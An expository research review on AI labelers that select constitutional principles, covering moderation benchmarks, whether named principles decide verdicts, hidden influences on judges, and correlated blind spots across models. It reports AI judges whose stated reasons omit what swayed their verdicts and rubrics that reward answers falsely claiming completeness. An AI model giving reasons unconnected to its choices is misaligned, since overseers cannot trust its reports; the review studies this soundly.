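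### Moderation with several policies at once

Content moderation is a practical version of the same problem. A platform has separate policies on subjects such as harassment, self-harm and fraud, and a model has to decide which of them a message violates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open models that classify text under whatever policy a developer supplies. The *Technical Report* (2025) on these models includes a test with several policies in the prompt, in which a model gets credit for a message only if it classifies the message correctly under every policy.

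OpenAI's internal moderation model succeeded on 52.2% of messages, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model on 46.3%, and GPT-5 with reasoning on 43.2%. To succeed on a message, a model must get every policy right, so these scores are lower than they would be if each policy counted separately. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right about 46% of the time. With ten policies, it would need to be right 93% of the time on each for the same result. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so nobody can work out the accuracy on each one from these figures.

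The test also measures relevance and compliance together. If someone asks how to help a suicidal friend, a self-harm policy is relevant, but the message doesn't violate it. A model that overlooks the policy will therefore give the same correct label as one that considers it carefully. But a labeler that overlooks the policy when writing an answer could do real harm, because the policy might also include guidance on how to respond.

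Two moderation systems from 2026 differ in whether the model chooses which policies to assess. In *LPG* (2026), the model first states the user's likely intent, then selects the relevant policies and assesses only those. *LPG* reports that settling the intent before looking at the policies was more robust than mixing the two steps. In *AdaGuard* (2026), the model gives a verdict on every policy, so it can't skip one, but it can limit its written reasoning to the policies it expects to be difficult. It can still reason too little about a policy it wrongly expects to be easy. A verdict of "compliance" also doesn't show whether the message follows the policy or the policy is irrelevant to it.

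### The wording of a rule and its purpose

Sometimes it is unclear whether a rule covers a case. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) uses the example of a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule meant to stop pets from disturbing customers. A blind customer with a well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose. A customer with a badly behaved monkey does the opposite. In the first of five experiments, 115 people and four models from 2024 rated whether someone had broken the rule in cases like these.

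Both the people and the models considered wording and purpose. The researchers also wrote new cases after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized people's answers to them. People and all four models relied slightly less on the wording in the new cases. In a later experiment, increasing reasoning effort didn't detectably change most reasoning models' judgments.

This is encouraging for self-selection, because a constitution's principles also have purposes that their wording doesn't fully capture. But everyone in the study received one rule and judged whether someone had broken it. Nobody had to notice the rule among others, which the models in *RuleArena* and *RuleWeaver* often failed to do.

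Ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also varied only about half as much as people's ratings of the same cases, even after Nunes and colleagues tuned each model's temperature to match the human spread as closely as possible. A labeler like this will treat a borderline principle the same way nearly every time, so repeated runs can agree on cases where people would disagree about whether the principle applies.

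## Do the principles a model names decide its verdict?

A labeler can name a relevant principle and then decide on other grounds. Suppose it compares two answers to a medical question, names the principle "be candid about what you do not know", and picks answer A. Answer A admits more uncertainty, but it is also longer and better formatted. A reader can't tell from the record whether candor, length or formatting decided the verdict.

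### Three tests

In a deletion test, a researcher removes the candor principle and runs the comparison again. If the labeler switches from answer A to answer B, the principle probably mattered, but the switch could also be noise, since Clifford and colleagues found that a model's votes can change between runs. To show an effect, deleting the principle therefore has to change more verdicts than a plain rerun does. An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret. Another principle may also favor answer A, or the labeler may have learned to value candor in earlier training and not need the principle in its prompt.

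In a substitution test, the researcher replaces the principle the labeler named with a different one, or reverses what the labeler wrote about it. If the verdict never changes, the labeler isn't using the text. If the verdict does change, the labeler can use the text, but when it picks the principles itself, it might still reach a verdict first and then choose principles to match.

In a consistency test, the labeler records which answer each principle favors, and the researcher checks whether the verdict follows from these findings, without altering anything. If every finding favors B and the labeler picks A, something other than the findings decided the verdict. A match is weaker evidence, because the labeler may have adjusted its findings to fit an answer it had already reached. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly distinguishes between written reasoning that is sufficient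 to determine an answer and reasoning that is necessary for it. Reasoning may be sufficient without being necessary, because the model can also get the answer directly from the prompt.

### Do verdicts follow from the findings?

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested six open models for consistency. They gave the models the correct findings on five criteria for each pair of answers, so the models didn't have to assess the answers themselves. The models had to pick an answer only if that answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, they had to call the pair undecided.

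All six models made no errors when one answer clearly won or the two were equal. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they wrongly picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Whenever a model chose the same answer in both orders, that answer had won on more criteria, although the instructions banned majority voting.

These models answered without reasoning first. In another test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. Current labelers can evidently apply a clear rule when the findings are also clear.

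Most constitutions contain no such rule, which is one reason a judge model and a majority vote over the same principles agreed only 73% of the time in Clifford and colleagues' study. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol 200 conflicting pairs in both orders without saying how to weigh the criteria. It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 comparisons, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off behind its choice. A labeler that does this may name its principles accurately but leave out what decided the case.

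The same study shows that a judge can pass a consistency test and still be wrong. The researchers took 23 pairs on which four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, and gave the judges the strict rule. GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid responses. Each time, its verdict followed correctly from its own findings, but those findings differed from the people's. It may have assessed the answers differently, or it may have preferred one answer and marked the criteria to match that preference.

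People's findings also fit their verdicts closely. Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule to human ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A rater's own findings contradicted that rater's overall choice in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, while the average findings of three other raters contradicted it in 28.8%. Raters may just have different standards, but a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every separate rating, would produce the same pattern.

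### Naming the error and scoring it too high

A judge can also correctly identify a flaw but give it too little weight. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers that high-school students wrote in real exams, 16 for each of 14 problems. Experts scored every answer step by step. Four models then received the problem, a reference solution with a marking scheme, and the student's answer, and had to analyze the steps before giving a score. The four models also graded 224 solutions that other models had written to the same problems.

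| Judge | Exact score, students | Off by 2+ points, students | Off by 2+ points, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second person regraded 50 of the student answers. Their scores matched the originals exactly 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more, so the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

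In one case, a student simplified a function incorrectly in the second line and used the result for the rest of the problem. Gemini called this a "Major Error" but gave credit for the later steps and scored the answer 11 out of 14. The expert gave it 2. In another, a student checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the pattern, then made a mistake in a sum. Gemini noted both faults but gave the answer 10 out of 14, while the expert gave it 5. Gemini's 10 was the sum of its scores for the two parts, 6 and 4, so a consistency test on the part scores would not detect a problem.

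Mao and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens. However, 26 of Gemini's 64 large disagreements with the experts were about how severely to penalize a mistake. Telling Gemini to verify the work before scoring raised its share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Similarly, naming the right principle is not enough if a labeler comparing two answers barely penalizes a serious violation.

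### Changing the criteria and the findings

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge whether answers to medical questions met a criterion. They then had another model rewrite the criterion to require the opposite. The judge reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right. An answer that doesn't mention a drug's side effects fails both a criterion that asks for a warning about them and one that asks for reassurance. But the judge did little better when the researchers kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that didn't. It changed its verdict in 37.7% of those cases.

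*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) edited the model's own findings instead. In one task, a model marks a chemistry answer against a checklist of weighted points and adds up the score. In another, it answers a few yes-or-no questions about a claim and then decides whether the claim is true. The researchers changed some of these entries and asked for a new verdict. The table shows how often the verdict followed from the findings before and after the edit.

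| Model | Grading, own findings | Grading, edited | Fact-checking, own findings | Fact-checking, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70% | 77% | 81% | 74% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 63% | 71% | 72% | 41% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 85% | 86% | 85% | 60% |

In grading, these models followed the edited findings at least as often as their own, so most of their failures were probably mistakes in adding up. In fact-checking, both Qwen models often ignored the edit. On average, the models in the study could judge 82% of the claims correctly without a checklist, so they needed it less. A labeler that already strongly prefers one of two answers may be in the same position.

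The models also tended to follow edits that introduced errors more readily than edits that corrected them. This may be because the incorrect findings came from harder cases. Even so, someone who corrects a labeler's finding can't assume a rerun will correct the verdict.

Somov and colleagues had more success when a program worked out the verdict from the model's findings. The gap between consistency before edits and consistency both before and after them then usually fell below three points. Developers could likewise have a labeler report a finding on each principle and have a program combine them. The verdict would then always follow from the findings, but the findings could still reflect a general preference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges assess each criterion separately to reduce such halo effects.

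### Influences that the model doesn't name

All of these experiments start with written principles or findings. Researchers can also change an irrelevant detail and check whether it affects the verdict without appearing in the stated reasons. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached made-up labels to pairs of answers, such as a date of 1950 on one and 2025 on the other, and then swapped the labels.

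On factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates. When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing, the change was 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned the dates in about half of their reasons on factual questions, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

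These judges are no longer current, and reasoning models generally disclose such influences more often, though still far from reliably. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

### Before or after the verdict?

Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the chosen answer first and the reason second. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on what comes before it. Let x be the case, z the named principles and v the verdict. The two orders correspond to different ways of generating the same pair:

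Principles first: P(z, v | x) = P(z | x) × P(v | x, z)

Verdict first: P(v, z | x) = P(v | x) × P(z | x, v)

If the model gives its verdict before naming principles, the verdict doesn't depend on z, so the principles can only justify it. Naming the principles first lets them shape the verdict but doesn't guarantee that they will. The model may lean toward an answer as soon as it reads the case, then name principles that favor it. A reasoning model may even settle the verdict in its reasoning, before it lists any principles in its reply.

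Fixing the reasons in advance can make a judge harder to sway. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) mostly used pairs of equivalent summaries, labeling one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program, then reversing the labels. Five small open models changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. When the models had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score from those notes alone, the rate fell to between 5% and 22%.

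Just telling the models to consider the criteria hardly helped, and 76% to 82% of verdicts still changed. But the published prompt for that version asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the models may have decided before writing anything about the criteria. The version with fixed notes also required quotations and split the work into steps, so its success may not be due to order alone.

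*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared writing a critique before each verdict with writing it afterwards. The judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, marked whether medical and scientific answers met given criteria. A larger model then checked whether each critique supported its verdict. Critiques written after the verdict matched it better in seven of eight settings.

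The match rate was usually higher when the model wrote its critique after the verdict, too late to influence it. One would expect this if the later critiques were justifications, since the model already knew which verdict it had to support. A high match rate is therefore poor evidence that the stated reasons influenced the verdict.

Verdict-first judging also gave the most accurate judgments in five of the eight settings. When the researchers used the judgments to train other models, it gave the best results in 12 of 16 cases, though many of the gains were small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), however, found that judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first.

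A developer who only wants accurate labels could therefore reasonably try asking for the principles either before or after the verdict. But for the constitution to affect the labels through the named principles, the developer has to ask for the principles first and then test whether they have any effect.

### Is the record worth keeping?

Even when the named principles only loosely determine the verdict, they give developers something to check. Pan and colleagues could see that in 153 of GPT-6.1-sol's 176 unsupported choices, every finding was correct but the model combined them badly, so better assessment of the answers wouldn't have helped. Gemini's comments in RealMath-Eval likewise showed that it had identified an error but given it too little weight. A score alone couldn't have distinguished this from missing the error.

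Developers can also count mismatches across thousands of labels. If a labeler often finds that candor favors one answer and then picks the other, candor probably has little weight in its verdicts. People can review those cases, or the developers can add a rule for the conflict. But keeping only the labels whose reasons match their verdicts would be risky because it would reward a labeler for justifying its choices well.

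The trained model does not receive this information when developers delete the named principles before training, as Sun and colleagues did in SELF-ALIGN. A reward model trained on preference labels alone has to infer why one answer won. If the candid answers also tend to be longer, it may learn to reward length.

If the principles didn't decide the verdicts, keeping them in the training data may teach a model to give plausible reasons that have little to do with its choices. Training can target the connection between reasons and choices, as Somov and colleagues did by rewarding models for following edited findings. After this training, Qwen-3 8B's verdicts in the grading task followed its findings both before and after an edit 73% of the time, up from 52%. In fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but the consistency between its findings and verdicts, measured the same way, fell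 from 31% to 29%.

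## Does a model overlook the same things when choosing principles as when judging?

A labeler that names its principles first can detect what matters in a case either when it chooses the principles or when it compares the answers. Omitting a principle does little harm if the labeler usually detects what it missed during the comparison. But if it tends to miss the same things both times, self-selection will fail where the labeler's judgment was already weak, which is where a constitution should help most.

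The argument for expecting this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One model both chooses the principles and judges the answers.
2. If the model doesn't notice something about a case, it won't name the principle that deals with it.
3. A principle that the model doesn't name has little effect on the verdict.
4. Therefore, the model will mostly leave out principles in cases that it would have misjudged anyway.

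The first premise is true of self-selection by definition, but the model may be given different text at each step. A labeler might choose principles from the question alone and then judge with both answers included, and an answer can draw attention to a problem that the question didn't.

The second premise has exceptions. A labeler that names the ethics principle for every case will name it even when it hasn't detected an ethical problem. A fixed list also shows the labeler every principle, and recognizing that one applies is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

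The third premise fits poorly with the evidence that named principles often don't decide the verdict. If the principles a labeler names only partly determine its verdict, considerations it never names may influence it too. The premise is safer when a judge does depend on its list, as in SALMON's self-praise test, where leaving out one principle led to a drop of over 70 points.

### An example with numbers

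Suppose 10% of cases fall in a labeler's blind spot. In those cases, each step misses the relevant principle with probability 0.8. In all other cases, each step misses it with probability 0.05. The overall miss rate for each step is:

0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

Suppose also that the two steps err independently within each kind of case. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

| Kind of case | Cases | Missed when choosing | Missed again when judging |
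|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Other | 900 | 45 | about 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 125 | about 66 |

The judge also missed 66 (53%) of the 125 principles that the selector missed. If the two steps were independent, the 12.5% miss rate would imply about 16.

Repeating the selection doesn't help much either. If the labeler chose principles three times and kept every principle it named, it would still miss the relevant one in 51% of the blind-spot cases (0.8³), but in only about 0.01% of the others. The developer would see the list of named principles grow and the overall miss rate fall, while a larger share of the remaining omissions would be in the blind spot.

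The probabilities are invented. To measure real ones, researchers would have to record what a labeler omits when choosing principles and what it overlooks when judging the same cases. Published experiments mostly measure one or the other.

### Criteria from the judge and criteria from people

*RubricBench* comes closest to testing the argument. It has 1,147 pairs of answers on chat, instruction following, science, coding and safety, and the better answer in each pair is known. For each prompt, two experts independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria both experts had agreed on. Most prompts have four to six criteria.

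The researchers then had each judge compare the answers without criteria, using criteria it had written from the prompt, and using the human criteria.

| Judge | No criteria | Its own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
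| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human criteria beat self-written ones by at least 22 points for every judge. The four strongest judges scored only about two or three points higher with their own criteria than with none. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on the same benchmark, in which GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without criteria and 60.3% with its own. These results fit the argument, because a model that lists only what it would have noticed anyway gains little by listing it.

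DeepSeek-v3.2 is the exception, gaining 19 points. But it started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so something about the answers was leading it to the wrong choice. Its own criteria may have helped by making it rely less on length or formatting, even if they covered little of what mattered.

Generating more criteria didn't raise scores. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% throughout. Refining its rubric changed Gemini-3-Flash's score by less than a point. Two human criteria per prompt, drawn at random, raised its score to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%. If the model omitted criteria at random, more samples should have recovered some of them and raised the score. The flat scores suggest that it consistently overlooks the same criteria, though noise from the extra criteria could also have cancelled out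 a gain.

### What the models left out

The researchers also measured recall, the share of the human criteria that appeared in the models' own rubrics. Recall ranged from 26% to 54% across five methods for generating rubrics. The method with the highest recall started from general criteria that people had chosen, so it had some help. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. The researchers call these hallucinations, but they include sensible criteria that the experts didn't think of.

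These recall figures look worse than they are, because two good rubrics for the same task can differ a lot. The matching was strict, counting a model's criterion only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as the human one. *DRACO* (2026) had GPT-5.4 write criteria for two different attempts at the same task, then matched the two sets against each other. Recall was only 43% and precision 48%. Some of that difference is legitimate, since different attempts can call for different criteria. Still, a recall near 50% may be about as high as this kind of measurement can show.

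The examples are more informative than the averages. In one, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries to the format used by MongoDB and wants it to "handle all the cases", which no program can do. The human criteria require the answer to state this, list the queries it supports, and implement those. The model's criteria instead require particular software libraries and a complete solution, so they favor an answer that falsely claims to cover everything over one that states its limits.

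In another example, a user asks how much 120,000 in savings will grow to over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human criteria require asking for the rate. The model's criteria check the arithmetic, so they favor an answer that assumes 3%.

In both cases the model assumed the request made sense and wrote criteria only for fulfilling it. A judge that makes the same assumption will rate the same bad answer highly. But both missing points are standard constitutional principles, and a labeler choosing from SELF-ALIGN's list would have seen a reminder of each.

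### The safety results

Accuracy was lowest on safety. Judges using model-written criteria chose the better answer in 25% to 39% of the safety pairs, depending on the method and the judge, compared with 89% to 95% using human criteria. At 25%, the criteria usually pointed to the wrong answer. In one example, a user asks for a fetishistic description of a real celebrity's headless body. The human criteria require a refusal, but a refusal fails all of the model's criteria, which require vivid detail about the neck stump.

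*RubricBench* attributes this to models lacking the safety awareness to propose a refusal. The instructions are probably also part of the cause. One method's published prompt tells the model to write a checklist for judging whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives" in the request. A model that follows this prompt will not write a criterion about refusing.

The later results in *Support Vector Rubrics* support this suspicion. With its own criteria, Gemini-3-Flash scored 50.0% on the safety pairs in that paper, against 25% to 29% in *RubricBench*. GPT-5.4 scored 51.2% with its own criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 48.8%. These scores are much better than 25% but no better than guessing. GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B had done slightly better with no criteria, at 56.3% and 60.0%. There were about 80 safety pairs, so those drops amount to four pairs and nine pairs, which is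 weak evidence that writing criteria made the judges worse on safety. GPT-OSS-120B reached 92.5% with human criteria, and the gap between that and 50% is much too large to be noise.

### Is this a shared blind spot?

The low scores come from *RubricBench*, which was built to be hard for judges. Its designers kept pairs in which the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. They also kept pairs on which judge models had reasoned badly, and prompts with several requirements, some unstated. The benchmark consists largely of cases from the blind spot in the worked example, so it can measure how models do in such cases but not how common those cases are.

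The study measured recall only on pairs that judges find difficult, which limits what it can show about overlap. Models wrote poor criteria for these pairs, as we would expect if they overlook the same things when choosing principles as when judging. But they may write equally poor criteria for easy pairs, where a judge would get the right answer anyway. Omissions would then be spread evenly across cases and cause visible errors only on the hard pairs. Researchers would also need to measure recall on easy pairs to tell which explanation is right.

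A small experiment in the same paper helps with the third premise. People and Gemini judged 100 of the pairs by both kinds of criteria.

| Judge | Human criteria | Gemini's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People scored 31 points lower when they judged by Gemini's criteria instead of the human ones. They could presumably see what was wrong with many of the answers, but that helped little when the list they had to judge by didn't mention it. So the premise holds for a judge that keeps strictly to its list, though a labeler allowed to consider other things might judge some of those cases correctly. Most of the loss came from the criteria, since replacing people with Gemini as the judge lowered scores by only 7 to 9 points.

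All these models wrote criteria from scratch, so the results apply more directly to judges like DeepSeek-GRM than to a labeler choosing principles from a constitution.

### Can reading a principle make a model notice?

Supporters of self-selection can reasonably reply that a model may easily spot a problem once it reads a principle about it, even if it wouldn't have thought of the problem unprompted. The gains from human criteria in *RubricBench* show this happening on a large scale. With those criteria, Gemini-3-Flash judged 85% of the pairs correctly, so it already had the ability and mostly lacked the right things to look for.

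A model can get useful criteria without an expert studying each prompt. Sun, Li and colleagues built a bank of criteria from existing preference data and had a small separate program pick six for each prompt. With these, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on *RubricBench*, compared with 59.0% using its own criteria and 83.1% using human ones. The 82.8% may be somewhat inflated because the preference data came from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of *RubricBench*'s pairs. The researchers removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the benchmark, but the bank could still reflect what HelpSteer3's reviewers tend to like.

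Giving a model a list of steps also reduces omissions when it writes an answer. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of cases about free expression from the European Court of Human Rights. The court works through four steps in such cases, one of which is whether the interference had a basis in law. Three law students judged that GPT-5.4 left out this step in about 10% of its assessments without guidance, and in about 2% when the prompt included an expert's description of the steps. They also rated its treatment of the steps as more thorough with the description, at 4.45 out of 5 instead of 3.95. Its predictions of the court's rulings didn't improve, but a change would have been hard to detect with only 22 cases, most of them violations.

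However, these results support the reply less than they seem to. The human criteria in *RubricBench* included only things that mattered for the prompt, so the judges benefited from people having already decided what was relevant. A labeler given a whole constitution still has to work out which principles matter for the prompt. In *RuleArena* and *RuleWeaver*, models given all the rules still left out many that applied.

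Another way to use the reply is to show the model something new between the two steps. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubricon* that current models can't properly judge their own rubrics, so just asking for a critique brings limited gains. In one part of their method, a model writes an answer designed to satisfy every criterion in its rubric. A reviewer model then sees only the task and this answer and points out what is missing. Any gap it finds becomes a new criterion. Another part does the same with answers that are deliberately bad in ways the rubric may not catch.

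The probes can only help if a model notices a fault in a finished answer that it didn't anticipate when it wrote the rubric. The complete method's rankings of answers aligned 9% better with those from expert rubrics than the best competing method's did. But the method also compares how often answers from a stronger and a weaker model meet each criterion, so the improvement can't all be credited to the probes.

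### When the criteria are right and the judge still fails

Even with human-written criteria, the judges in *RubricBench* got 15% to 27% of the pairs wrong. In one case, a programmer asked for a complete replacement for a function that places planets in a game. The first answer supplied the whole function and the second only part of it. The judge wrote that the second answer failed the requirement to be complete, then chose it because it explained the problem better. In another case, the judge counted how many criteria each answer met, although the rubric treated some of them as essential.

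The impossible SQL task appears among these failures too. The human rubric required working code for a limited set of queries. Even with this rubric, the judge chose an answer whose code compiled but whose conversion logic consisted only of comments. Models therefore failed on this task both when writing criteria and when applying good ones, and both times they gave more weight to how the code was built than to what it could do. The paper doesn't report whether the same model made both mistakes, and one task can't establish a pattern, but this is the kind of case we would expect if the argument is right.

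### Noticing without judging badly

Another assumption in the argument is that a model that is bad at noticing will be bad at judging. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that a model can be better at one than at the other. They had six models and a group of ordinary people respond to moral scenarios by listing the relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons and reaching a conclusion. Almost 600 other people then compared the responses in pairs, for each of two sets of scenarios.

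No model did significantly worse than people at any step on scenarios from published research. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features in these scenarios. The weakest at this step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would beat the human response about 41% of the time, according to the study's statistical model. But none of the six was significantly worse than people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

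Poor noticing didn't spoil the later steps, but this may not be good news for a labeler, because the assessors judged each conclusion partly by how well it combined the features that the same response had listed. A response could overlook something important and still draw a clear conclusion from the rest. The researchers also note that they did not design the study to measure whether weakness at one step goes with weakness at another. The human responses were the best of several, so the comparison was a little unfair to the models.

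Newer models are at least more consistent in what they notice. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight models 1,000 moral scenarios, with and without distractions such as an unrelated story or chat history. The distractions changed how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This is encouraging for a labeler that must pick principles from a long, messy conversation. However, the test compares a model's list only with its own earlier list, so it can't detect a consideration that the model overlooks every time.

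### Do different models miss the same things?

If one model overlooks certain things, a developer might have a second model check the chosen principles or judge the answers. This helps only if the second model overlooks different things, and research on other tasks suggests that models often overlook the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this similarity could come from errors in the answer keys, which would mark good models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

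A judge will accept a mistake that it would make itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those weaker than itself because it approved wrong answers that it would also have given. Self-selection has a further problem because the same model often writes the answers too. If both answers ignore a principle because the model never thought of it, neither will be better on that point, and even a perfect judge's label will contain no information about the principle.

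Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of judges gains from having more members. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. Kohli calculated the average correlation φ between two models' errors, where 0 means that an error by one model makes an error by the other no more likely, and 1 means that they always err together. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much as a panel of k is roughly:

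effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but they would almost always have been right if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

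Sentences that people disagreed about explained only 7% of that gap, so the models weren't just failing on ambiguous sentences. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard a sentence is for a model. Some sentences may be hard for every model but not for people, and for a developer those would still be a shared blind spot.

Kohli's correlation can be put into the earlier example. If two models each miss a share m of relevant principles, and their misses have correlation φ, then:

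P(second model misses | first model misses) = m + φ(1 − m)

With m at 12.5% and φ at 0.391, the second model misses 47% of what the first one missed, compared with 53% when a single model does both jobs. On these assumptions, using a different model would barely help. But the sentence task is very different from choosing principles, and most of the models in Kohli's panel are now old, so the real correlation could be well above or below 0.39.

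Models also tend to make similar errors on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

In the legal study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, although the best single model scored 90.5% and a majority vote scored 84.3%. On an exam, this helps only if someone knows which model to believe, but a developer selecting principles could keep every principle that any model names. Fewer relevant principles would be missed. Some of those kept would be irrelevant, however, and extra principles can make a judge worse on questions with one right answer. The method would also still miss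 any principle that every model overlooks.

### Agreement without correctness

Shared errors also make it hard to detect omissions by comparing models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch) provides the clearest evidence about judging by written criteria. A decision model is a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, so one might expect it to make different mistakes from a language model that reasons before it answers.

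Rao and Callison-Burch collected the errors that two decision models made most confidently on seven sets of human ratings of essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. Three language models judged the same items by the same criteria. The language models repeated 96.0% of one decision model's errors and 86.5% of the other's, compared with about 50% and 48% expected if the errors were independent. Using each company's more expensive model lowered these figures only to 94.8% and 79.8%.

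On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. For one collection of chatbot answers, the judges' agreement averaged 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with people, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who checked one judge against another would have thought the ratings much more reliable than they were.

Some of these errors are open to dispute. Several people had rated the item in 72 of the first decision model's confident errors, and they had disagreed with one another on 62 of those. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top grade. In that case the gap would be in the criteria rather than in the models. Likewise, if a constitution leaves out something its writers take for granted, every labeler may misread it in the same way, and their agreement will hide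 the problem.

The human rights study found a similar pattern among stronger judges. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had carried out each legal step. Their agreement with one another was 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement, but each judge's correlation with the law students' average rating was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with a pattern that models share rather than with human judgment.

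That conclusion is a little strong for 22 cases and three students. The students' agreement with one another was 0.09 on the same scale, although their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Nearly all the ratings were 4s and 5s, which leaves little variation for a judge to match. The models and the students also agreed on which set of instructions produced the best assessments. The judges don't share a standard for everything, since their agreement with one another fell to 0.08 on conciseness.

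When two labeling models disagree about whether a principle applies, a person should look at the case, because at least one model is wrong or the principle is unclear. But models can agree that no other principle applies when both have missed one. A developer who sends only disagreements for human review will never see these shared omissions, and would also need people to check a random sample of the cases where the models agree.

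## Is self-selection better than random sampling or a separate selector?

A labeler that chooses its own principles tends to leave out the same ones in the same kinds of cases. Random sampling avoids this pattern but misses relevant principles much more often. A separate selector is another model or program that chooses principles for the labeler, and its mistakes depend on what it learned from.

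### What a random draw misses

Suppose a constitution has 16 principles, two of which are relevant to the case. If the developer draws three different principles at random, the chance of getting at least one relevant one is:

1 − (14/16 × 13/15 × 12/14) = 35%

The draw includes both 2.5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of including at least one, the developer would have to draw 11 of the 16 principles, and might as well use all of them.

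Drawing three of the 16 principles at random leaves out any given principle 81% of the time (13/16). The labeler in the earlier invented example left out the relevant principle in 80% of the cases in its blind spot and in 5% of the others. Random drawing would therefore leave out the relevant principle about as often in every case as that labeler does in its blind spot.

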